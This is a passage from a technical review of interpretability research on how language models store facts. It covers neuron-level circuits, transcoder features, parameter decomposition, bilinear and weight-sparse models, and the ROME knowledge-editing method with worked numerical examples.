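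Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured the activations before the output matrix instead. They tested subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and took the highest-scoring units as the circuit. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, they set all other units to their average values and checked how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained on 40 new pairs. They also ablated only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

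Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from MLP outputs. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results. But the circuits in Llama were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features until Arora and colleagues changed how they scored the units.

At first they used integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons. They replaced it with RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each nonlinearity as constants for a given prompt. This makes the model much closer to linear. A neuron's score is the change in its activation multiplied by its slope in the simplified model. RelP also halves the slopes where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers. Without the halving, if a neuron computed 3 × 4 = 12, each factor would get credit for the full 12, for a total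 of 24.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) checked such scores against activation patching, which measures each effect directly but takes much longer. They used sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for a standard method based on ordinary gradients.

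With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on the agreement task, about as many units as with autoencoder features. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons, although a neuron that appears in the circuit at two tokens is counted twice among the 200. The attention layers also ran as normal, so the 200 neurons did not produce the behaviour alone. The task is also fairly easy for a small circuit, because it only requires a choice between two verb forms. For one sentence type, the five highest-scoring neurons at the last word before the verb were all in the last three layers (29 to 31), where a neuron can make one form more likely almost directly.

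### The capital of Texas, traced through neurons

A harder test is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B the same question and found 257 neurons with high scores. They used existing, automatically written descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

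The groups match those in the Claude study, which is striking because the model and the kind of unit are different. But some of the agreement comes from how the researchers selected neurons. They chose fewer than a tenth of them by hand and already knew which steps to look for. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many tokens.

The interventions are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states.

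They then tested a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions of this kind. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. The neuron evidently matters for the step from a state to its capital, but it has the same output vector for every state, so it can't be what distinguishes Austin from Sacramento. It resembles the general country-to-capital update in GPT-2 Medium more than a neuron that stores a fact.

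### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoder features lead to such similar circuits, some of the features may be neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to handle gated neurons, whose activation (aᵢ·x) σ(gᵢ·x) can be negative. When gᵢ·x is large and positive, the activation is roughly the product of the two dot products. For example, if gᵢ·x is 3, the activation is about 12 when aᵢ·x is 4 and about −12 when aᵢ·x is −4. Large positive activations occur mainly for inputs that point along the sum of the two input vectors, gᵢ + aᵢ, and large negative ones for inputs along the difference, gᵢ − aᵢ. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can indicate unrelated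 things. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, each with one input direction and one output direction.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders studied, these features form a distinct cluster.

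Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder but are active much more often than the rest. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, they made up about 7 percent of one transcoder's features but 53 percent of its activations, at a threshold of 0.7. Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features' share of activations in the second half of the model ranged from 14 to 59 percent and exceeded 50 percent in seven. The share depends on the threshold and the layer. It was 83 percent at a threshold of 0.6 in a single layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B.

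Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had reported a much weaker match. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 3.2 percent of transcoder features had an output direction whose similarity to some neuron's was above 0.9, and 66 percent had no match above 0.3. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues used a stricter threshold and an earlier layer, and counted features rather than activations.

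### Are the other features real?

A feature that corresponds to something in the MLP should reappear when the transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. In one pair, each transcoder had about 262,000 features. About 20,400 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and 12,600 of the matched features were neuron features. Many of the unmatched features had stayed close to their random starting directions.

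Those transcoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each token. The result was quite different for JumpReLU transcoders. With the same number of features, about 67,000 reappeared, but the transcoder had only about 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not explained these features, which weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

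A second test used the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each of a layer's output numbers changes with each input number. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one matrix for each active feature, so one can calculate how much each group of features contributes. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed a Jacobian from only the MLP's most active neurons. In the late layers, it matched the MLP's full Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder's did.

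This result fits the idea that most other features do not reflect how the MLP computes its output. But the test somewhat favours neurons, because the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum of matrices, one per neuron. The test also measures only responses to very small changes, and replacing "Michael Jordan" with "Michael Duncan" is a large change.

An experiment on addition suggests that the remaining features can matter. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing these neurons lowers the model's accuracy from about 94 to 24 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions as these neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, but removing just the 63 that closely match neurons lowered it only to 75.2 percent. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them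 as artefacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy much further, so they may partly duplicate what the closely matching features do.

### Reconstruction and weak activations

Transcoders are still better at reproducing an MLP's output from a few active units. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than from always predicting the average output. They reduced this error by training a linear map to correct each layer's output. The reconstruction was still worse than a transcoder's, but the model's next-word probabilities were closer to those of the original model than they were with transcoders.

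Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour. This may be right, but their comparison is uneven because they trained the linear maps partly to match the original model's predictions, and the neurons then did better on that same measure.

Neurons are also harder to interpret when they activate weakly. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which of the two another text activates. Results for neurons and transcoder features were similar when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when the texts covered the whole range of activations. A neuron that looks readable from its top examples may therefore also respond weakly to many other things.

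### A small circuit of neurons with many roles

A circuit is sparse if few neurons matter for a particular behaviour, but those neurons don't necessarily have a single meaning each. Suppose a model with 459,000 neurons can perform 100,000 tasks and uses 200 neurons for each. Every circuit is then tiny, but the average neuron belongs to about 44 of them.

The neurons in the agreement circuit show signs of this. Several respond to something relevant, such as plural nouns in different languages. But the description of one mentions the word "Times" for positive activations and words that introduce lists for negative ones. Another responds positively to the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural forms in languages other than English. Splitting that neuron by sign helps, since only one of its two meanings applies at a time.

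Splitting is not always enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22. When their activations are positive, the first responds to "red" but also to "transparent", the second to various colour words, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None means only "red", but together they narrow the meaning down. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red" and whose directions did not closely match any single neuron. One feature's output direction had a similarity of 0.73 to that of the best single neuron and 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons. Here the transcoder seems to have found a cleaner unit by combining a handful of neurons, far fewer than the "extremely many" of the earlier view.

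Automatic readability tests can hide how unclear most units are. Ye and colleagues used one in which a language model describes a unit and then predicts from the description which new texts will activate it. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78, but neurons with random weights scored 0.68. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token raised the real neurons' score to 0.77, which again suggests that their strong activations are easier to read than their weak ones.

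One of the researchers also judged 50 randomly chosen units of each kind without knowing which kind each was. The researcher saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. Neurons therefore did about as well as autoencoder features, but most units of both kinds were unreadable. This is only one person's judgement of one layer, but it is a useful check on the paper's title.

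Even a circuit of readable neurons could be too complicated to understand. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections between neurons on the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness. They list the large number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation, and suggest grouping neurons and describing them better.

These results suggest that neurons can help trace what a model does. Using neurons requires no further training, and a replacement for them may add less than its many features suggest. But the older claim that one usually can't assign a neuron a single meaning still holds, especially if one considers all of its activations.

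### Word pairs and the early layers

The evidence for neurons is weakest in the early layers, where the model does much of its processing of a subject. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs with nine transcoders and kept the 25 most influential features per token. Neuron features made up 38 to 72 percent of these in the last third of the layers, but only 11 to 27 percent in the first third. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make transcoders less likely to copy them.

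They also tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers. For each pair, they looked for the unit that best separated texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair at all:

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
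| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed experts | 20.1% | not tested |

Almost no neuron in the first two models mainly detects one of these pairs. Transcoder features do much better, though the result depends on the transcoder's training. Another type of transcoder for Qwen 3 4B matched only 2.6 percent of the pairs.

A small group of neurons can still distinguish a word pair that none of them detects cleanly. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using the best eight neurons in a layer ranked a text with the pair above one without it at least 98 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 89 percent for the best single neuron. This shows that the pair can be read from the neurons' activations, but the model may not use the same combination.

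Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks the experts for each token. Each layer has about 92,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Having so many more neurons presumably allows more of them to have a narrow role. If this holds for other mixture-of-experts models, their neurons may be easier to read than those of the older models in most studies of factual recall. So far the evidence comes from one model and one kind of test.

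The word pairs matter for facts because a name such as "Michael Jordan" poses the same problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, some early neurons, the entity cells, respond to the names of popular entities. For a less famous athlete, a circuit of neurons would probably be easiest to read in the later layers, where the residual stream already contains the sport, and hardest in the early layers that link the name to the sport.

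## Can the weights themselves be split into readable parts?

Parameter decomposition analyzes a model's weights instead of its neurons or a trained replacement for them. It splits the weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, with the aim that each part does one job. A part can span several neurons, and changing it changes the model itself.

### What a part should look like

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers may contribute to this. All the network's weights form one very long vector, and Braun and colleagues argue that the fact corresponds to a single vector of the same length. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but on any other input one could delete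 that part of the weights without affecting the output.

They require the parts to be faithful, minimal and simple. Parts are faithful if they sum to the original weights, minimal if the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and simple if each has a low rank and lies in few layers. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one part. Splitting the network by neuron would be faithful, but if neurons have many roles, the network would need more neurons on each input than it would need better-chosen parts.

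The two-by-two matrix that stores three capitals shows what a good decomposition could look like. It is the sum of three products, one each for France, Japan and Kenya, and each query needs only its own product. Two products would also be enough to build the matrix, but then at least one query would need both. Standard matrix factorisations, such as singular value decomposition, give at most two parts here, so they can't separate the three facts.

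### From toy networks to a language model

The first method, attribution-based decomposition, gave each part as many parameters as the whole network. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for an input, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues tested it on the tiny network that represents five features in two dimensions. All five recovered columns of the weight matrix pointed in almost exactly the right direction but were about a tenth too short. They also decomposed a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Most parts matched one function each, even when the neurons were split between two layers, but some mixed in a second function.

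The method needed far too much computation for a language model, and it worked only if the researchers chose its settings well, including the number of active parts. Gradients can also be a poor measure of how much a part matters. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They used much smaller pieces, each confined to one matrix, and trained a function to predict which pieces the network needs on each input. To check the predictions, they weakened the pieces predicted to be unneeded by random amounts. The new method also eliminated the shrinkage, but they still tested it only on toy networks.

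Random weakening rarely hits on the most damaging combination. In adversarial parameter decomposition, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for that combination. The method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ. Each piece responds to the direction v in its input and writes the direction u to its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact.
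2. At each token, let a second network predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece, based on the model's internal activations. The remainder always gets 0.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from nothing to full.
4. Choose these numbers in two ways, at random and by a search for the values that change the model's output the most.
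5. Train the pieces and the second network to keep the output close to the original in both cases. At the same time, penalise high importance, pieces that matter on many tokens, and a large remainder.

The penalty on frequent use discourages a piece from combining unrelated jobs, as some pieces otherwise did for positive and negative inputs.

The search matters because deleting all the unneeded pieces together can hide their effects. Suppose one piece raises the score of "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so the method has to count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a sham decomposition with one invented piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text alone. This decomposition doesn't explain how the model works, but it would pass a test that always removes all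 the other pieces, so the test also has to try leaving some of them on.

In the example with three capitals, the decomposition into France, Japan and Kenya pieces passes this test. For a query about France, only the France piece has an importance of 1, and Paris scores highest whatever strengths the search picks for the other two. If the search removes the Japan piece and keeps the Kenya piece, Paris scores 1.25, Tokyo −0.25 and Nairobi −1.

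### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding table. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With every piece at full strength and no remainder, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 with random weakening and 2.94 with only the pieces of non-zero importance. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160, when the output bore little resemblance to the original. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces still matter a great deal.

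When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting. But the pieces had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objective, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage, although they did better on objectives other than the one used in training.

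To measure how readable the pieces were, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, then asked the model to find the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as the test ignored importance values below 0.1.

The clearest advantage over transcoders was less feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number of available pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders used nearly every extra feature available. A narrow piece that duplicates part of a broader one would disturb the output whenever the search switched it on, so training should rarely produce one. This is some evidence that the number of pieces depends on the model and not just on the researchers'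 settings.

### Pronouns, brackets and emoticons

Neither of the two main case studies concerns a stored fact. In the first, the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", with a probability of 0.586. One route to this prediction starts with pieces in the first MLP layer that respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the gender information to "lost". Another route starts from the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The association between "princess" and "female" is a little like a fact, but it is part of the word's meaning. One of the pieces also responds to scientific text, so it isn't fully readable.

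The case is more useful as a warning about small circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that, with everything else deleted, were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. When they let the search switch other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that held up reasonably well needed 150 pieces, and they did not try to explain all of them. The circuit in the second case study, on closing an angle bracket, needed 158.

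They also edited the model by hand. One piece in the third MLP layer was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its output direction u with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adapters to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. An adapter trained on only ten examples was better on text around emoticons but worse on text in general.

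This shows that a person can use a piece's apparent meaning to make a predictable change. But the researchers chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed specific to them, and emoticon use is much easier to change than one of thousands of facts about similar people.

### Do the pieces stay readable in larger models?

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested adversarial decomposition on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. They compared it with their own method, activation-supported decomposition, which pairs each piece of the matrix with a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder. A piece is active only when its feature is active, and the active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the output of the whole model.

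| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out found, adversarial (chance: 20%) | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out found, activation-supported | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of edits relative to random edits, adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits relative to random edits, activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

In the edits, Cao and colleagues removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and compared the change in that feature with the change in all others. By both measures, the adversarial pieces were close to useless in the two larger models. Cao and colleagues designed a rival method and may not have found the best settings for the older one, but their comparison casts serious doubt on whether the results on the four-layer model will carry over to larger ones.

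However, nothing in the rival method's training objective makes the pieces sum to the original weights, and the method does not test arbitrary combinations of those pieces. Cao and colleagues note that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so it may share the transcoder's weakness of reproducing an output by different steps from the model's. The matrix they chose from Qwen3-8B also belongs to an attention layer, so their largest test provides no evidence about MLPs.

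They also decomposed all of GPT-2 Small, and one example comes closer to factual knowledge. In the layer 7 MLP, a piece of the input matrix is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It interacts strongly with a piece of the output matrix that promotes features for news, papers and tabloids. It is a fact that NBC is a news organisation, but this pair of pieces treats all three broadcasters alike. It seems to hold a generalisation about a category, a kind of shared structure that unrelated facts lack.

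### Changing the nonlinearity

If existing models resist decomposition, one could build models that are easier to take apart. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed the function σ from the gated MLP, which leaves

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx))

The layer can still combine features, because it multiplies them. But every output is now a sum of products of two inputs, which ordinary linear algebra can handle. For any output direction, such as the one that promotes "basketball", the weights give a symmetric matrix Q, and the layer's output in that direction is

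xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + … + λ_d(e_d·x)²

The vectors e are the eigenvectors of Q, which are all at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues λ are their weights. The formula is exact and requires no data.

The neuron for Michael Jordan shows how to read it. With a for "Michael" and b for "Jordan", a bilinear layer can compute the product ab, which equals

(a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

The first eigenvector is "Michael plus Jordan", with a positive eigenvalue, and the second is "Michael minus Jordan", with a negative one. If only one name is present, the two terms cancel. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. An output feature that promotes words such as "good" after "not" had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. To activate, it required both a negation and a feature for negative words like "bad".

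In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features of an MLP layer, with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. The output features came from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis of a deep model depends on more than the weights. The analysis also covers one layer at a time. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, the number of eigenvectors to follow grows exponentially with the number of layers.

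Removing the nonlinearity hurts performance only slightly. In a six-layer model, the usual SwiGLU design needed 6 percent less data to reach the same loss, but the two designs performed almost equally when given the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing its nonlinearity during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long without the change.

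### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

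They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, holding the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. One circuit, with only nine connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

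*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining individual weights have a readable role, unlike those in ordinary models.

Small circuits can mislead here too. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten units. Bushnaq and colleagues had the same problem with their six pieces. The result casts doubt on the search for circuits more than on sparse training.

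Sparse weights reduce performance much more than bilinear layers do. At a fixed size, sparser models are worse at predicting text, and Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. Early experiments used a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one, which would bring back the question of whether the two models reach their outputs by the same steps.

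### What would a table of arbitrary facts look like?

None of these methods can make a list of unrelated facts shorter, because any complete description has to include every answer. An MLP layer that stores a million facts in 8 million weights is already about as compact as the list. At best, these methods can produce a version that is easier to read, and it will probably be longer.

Parameter decomposition would most naturally use one piece per fact. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, each piece has 5,000 numbers, so a million pieces would need 5 billion numbers to describe 4 million weights. This could still be acceptable, because the method is designed to use few pieces per input, and here it could use just one. But the second network would have to recognise which fact each query is about in order to mark the right piece. It receives activations from all layers, so it could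 do this using later layers, where the answer is already visible. We might then get a list of the facts without an explanation of how the model finds them.

Cross-talk would also make the true decomposition fail the test. With 10,000 facts in a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, cross-talk stays around 0.1, against a signal of 1, only because thousands of tiny contributions cancel out. If each fact is a separate piece, the adversarial search can keep just the pieces that raise the score of one particular wrong answer. About 5,000 pieces do, by roughly 0.0006 each, so together they add about 3 to its score, enough for it to outscore the right answer.

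Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that a search can exploit noise from unused pieces in this way, and that requiring complete robustness would rule out some valid decompositions. They limit the problem by making the search use the same choice for a whole batch of texts, because noise that favours a wrong answer to one question has no consistent effect on others. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

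Bilinear layers have too few eigenvectors to represent many facts separately. With 1,000 dimensions, the matrix for "basketball" has at most 1,000 eigenvectors, and Michael Jordan alone used two in the example. If the layer links several thousand players to basketball, the eigenvectors must mix them. The formula is still exact, but reading it would be no easier than reading polysemantic neurons. Pearce and colleagues expect similar difficulty whenever many eigenvectors matter.

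A weight-sparse layer could hold the most readable table of facts. Suppose every first name, surname, relation and answer had its own coordinate in the residual stream. One neuron could then store a fact with three input weights, one output weight and a threshold. A million facts would take 5 million non-zero parameters, fewer than the 8 million weights of the ordinary layer. But they would need a million neurons instead of 4,000, and a much wider residual stream. Gao and colleagues' tasks all concern Python code, so their results don't show whether training would produce such a table.

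The description of the MLP could be short if the facts are stored elsewhere. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the subject embeddings contained the answers and the MLP only selected the right one. A few pieces per relation might be enough to describe that selection. But the facts would then be in the embedding table, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose.

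## How is a fact rewritten in MLP weights?

We can change a model's answer to a factual question without first finding the part of the weights that holds the old answer. The main knowledge-editing methods calculate a change to the output matrix of one or more MLP layers that should give a new output for the chosen subject and leave other outputs almost unchanged. These methods treat each MLP layer as a whole, where the key k is the full list of neuron activations and the output matrix W turns it into the value Wk.

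### ROME: a new value for one subject

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their conclusions from causal tracing. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME changes a single MLP layer in the middle of the model, in three steps.

ROME first finds the key. It runs the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the activations of the layer's 6,400 neurons at the last token of the name. These activations depend partly on the preceding words, so ROME averages them over 50 short openings, each 2 to 10 tokens long, that the model generates itself.

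Next, ROME looks for a value v, a vector of 1,600 numbers that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at the end of the name. The weights stay fixed during this search. Gradient descent adjusts v to minimise

−log P(Paris | question, v) + KL(predictions with v, original predictions)

The first term is small when "Paris" is likely. The second measures how far the model's predictions for the prompt "Space Needle is a" have moved from the original ones, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a building. This matters because the averaged key represents only the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model processes the name before it reaches "downtown", so the layer will add much the same value whatever follows the name.

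The last step changes W so that it maps k to v.

### Changing one output and disturbing the others least

Many matrices map k to v, and ROME chooses the one that disturbs the existing memory least. Suppose the layer already stores keys k₁ to k_n with values v₁ to v_n, and that W is the matrix with the smallest total squared error, ‖Wk₁ − v₁‖² + … + ‖Wk_n − v_n‖². We add a change Δ to W. Because W is already the best fit, the error grows by exactly

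‖Δk₁‖² + ‖Δk₂‖² + … + ‖Δk_n‖²

ROME minimises this sum under the condition that (W + Δ)k = v. If we write r = v − Wk for the difference between the new output and the old one, the condition becomes Δk = r.

The stored keys affect the result only through one matrix:

C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + … + k_nk_nᵀ

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, meaning that the average key is not subtracted. Its entry in row i and column j is large if neurons i and j are often strongly active together. Nobody has a list of the keys that a pretrained model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

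This is a standard problem of least squares with an equality constraint. Using a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, the condition for a minimum is ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. Inserting this into Δk = r gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and therefore

Δ = r (kᵀC⁻¹) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change is one column vector times one row vector, which is what "rank one" means. It has the same form as a single fact in a linear associative memory. For any other key q, the output changes by

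Δq = r × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every other subject therefore receives some fraction of the change r, and C⁻¹ keeps this fraction small for keys in directions common in ordinary text.

### An edit with two neurons

Consider a layer with two neurons and two outputs, the scores of "Seattle" and "Paris". The Space Needle has the key k = (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, has the overlapping key q = (0.6, 0.8). The output matrix has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so both landmarks score 1 for Seattle and 0 for Paris. We want the output for the Space Needle to be (0, 1), so the required change is r = (−1, 1).

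If we ignore the covariance, the simplest change is Δ = r kᵀ, with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). This change places the Space Needle in Paris, as intended. But the dot product of k and q is 0.6, so the market receives 60 percent of the change. Its scores become 0.4 for Seattle and 0.6 for Paris, which wrongly places it in Paris too.

Now suppose that a sample of text contains the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The matrix C then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and ROME's formula gives

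Δ = r × (1, −0.5)

which has the rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The results for both versions are:

| | Space Needle: Seattle, Paris | Pike Place Market: Seattle, Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Edit without the covariance | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Edit with the covariance | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

Using the covariance reduces the market's share of the change from 60 to 20 percent, and Seattle stays ahead. The simple change adds 1, 0 and 1 times r to the outputs for the three sample keys, while ROME adds 1, −0.5 and 0.5 times r. ROME therefore alters the output for the key (0, 1), which the simple change left alone, but it lowers the sum of the squared multipliers from 2 to 1.5.

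### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues also introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. It has become a standard test, with three main measures:

- Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new answer has a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalisation applies the same test to paraphrases of the question.
- Specificity uses similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other landmarks in Seattle, and is the percentage of cases in which that answer still has a higher probability than the new one.

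An overall score is the harmonic mean of these three measures, which is low if any of them is low. Some studies also measure fluency, which falls when the edited model repeats itself, and consistency, which compares the model's text about the subject with reference texts.

All three main measures compare only two answers. A model that chose between them at random would score about 50 on each, so a result near 50 indicates failure rather than partial success. A model can score 100 for efficacy even if the new answer is not its top prediction. The older question-answering dataset zsRE requires the answer to be the top prediction, but its specificity test uses randomly chosen facts, which an edit is less likely to affect than facts about similar subjects.

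In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each editing one fact, ROME scored 100.0 for efficacy, 96.4 for generalisation and 75.4 for specificity, compared with a specificity of 78.1 before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached the same efficacy, but its specificity was only 40.4, so the fine-tuned model often gave the new answer for other subjects too. Meng and colleagues also tried to edit facts through the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues, but this raised efficacy only from 22.2 in the unedited model to 28.7. This suggests that the whole-layer reading is a much better basis for editing.

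ROME can also change what the model writes about a subject more broadly. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with a more cautious form of fine-tuning. They more often judged the text from the model edited with ROME consistent with the inserted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

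### MEMIT: thousands of facts in several layers

Repeating ROME does not scale to large numbers of edits. In GPT-J, it worked well for up to ten edits in a row but was getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and divides each change among several layers.

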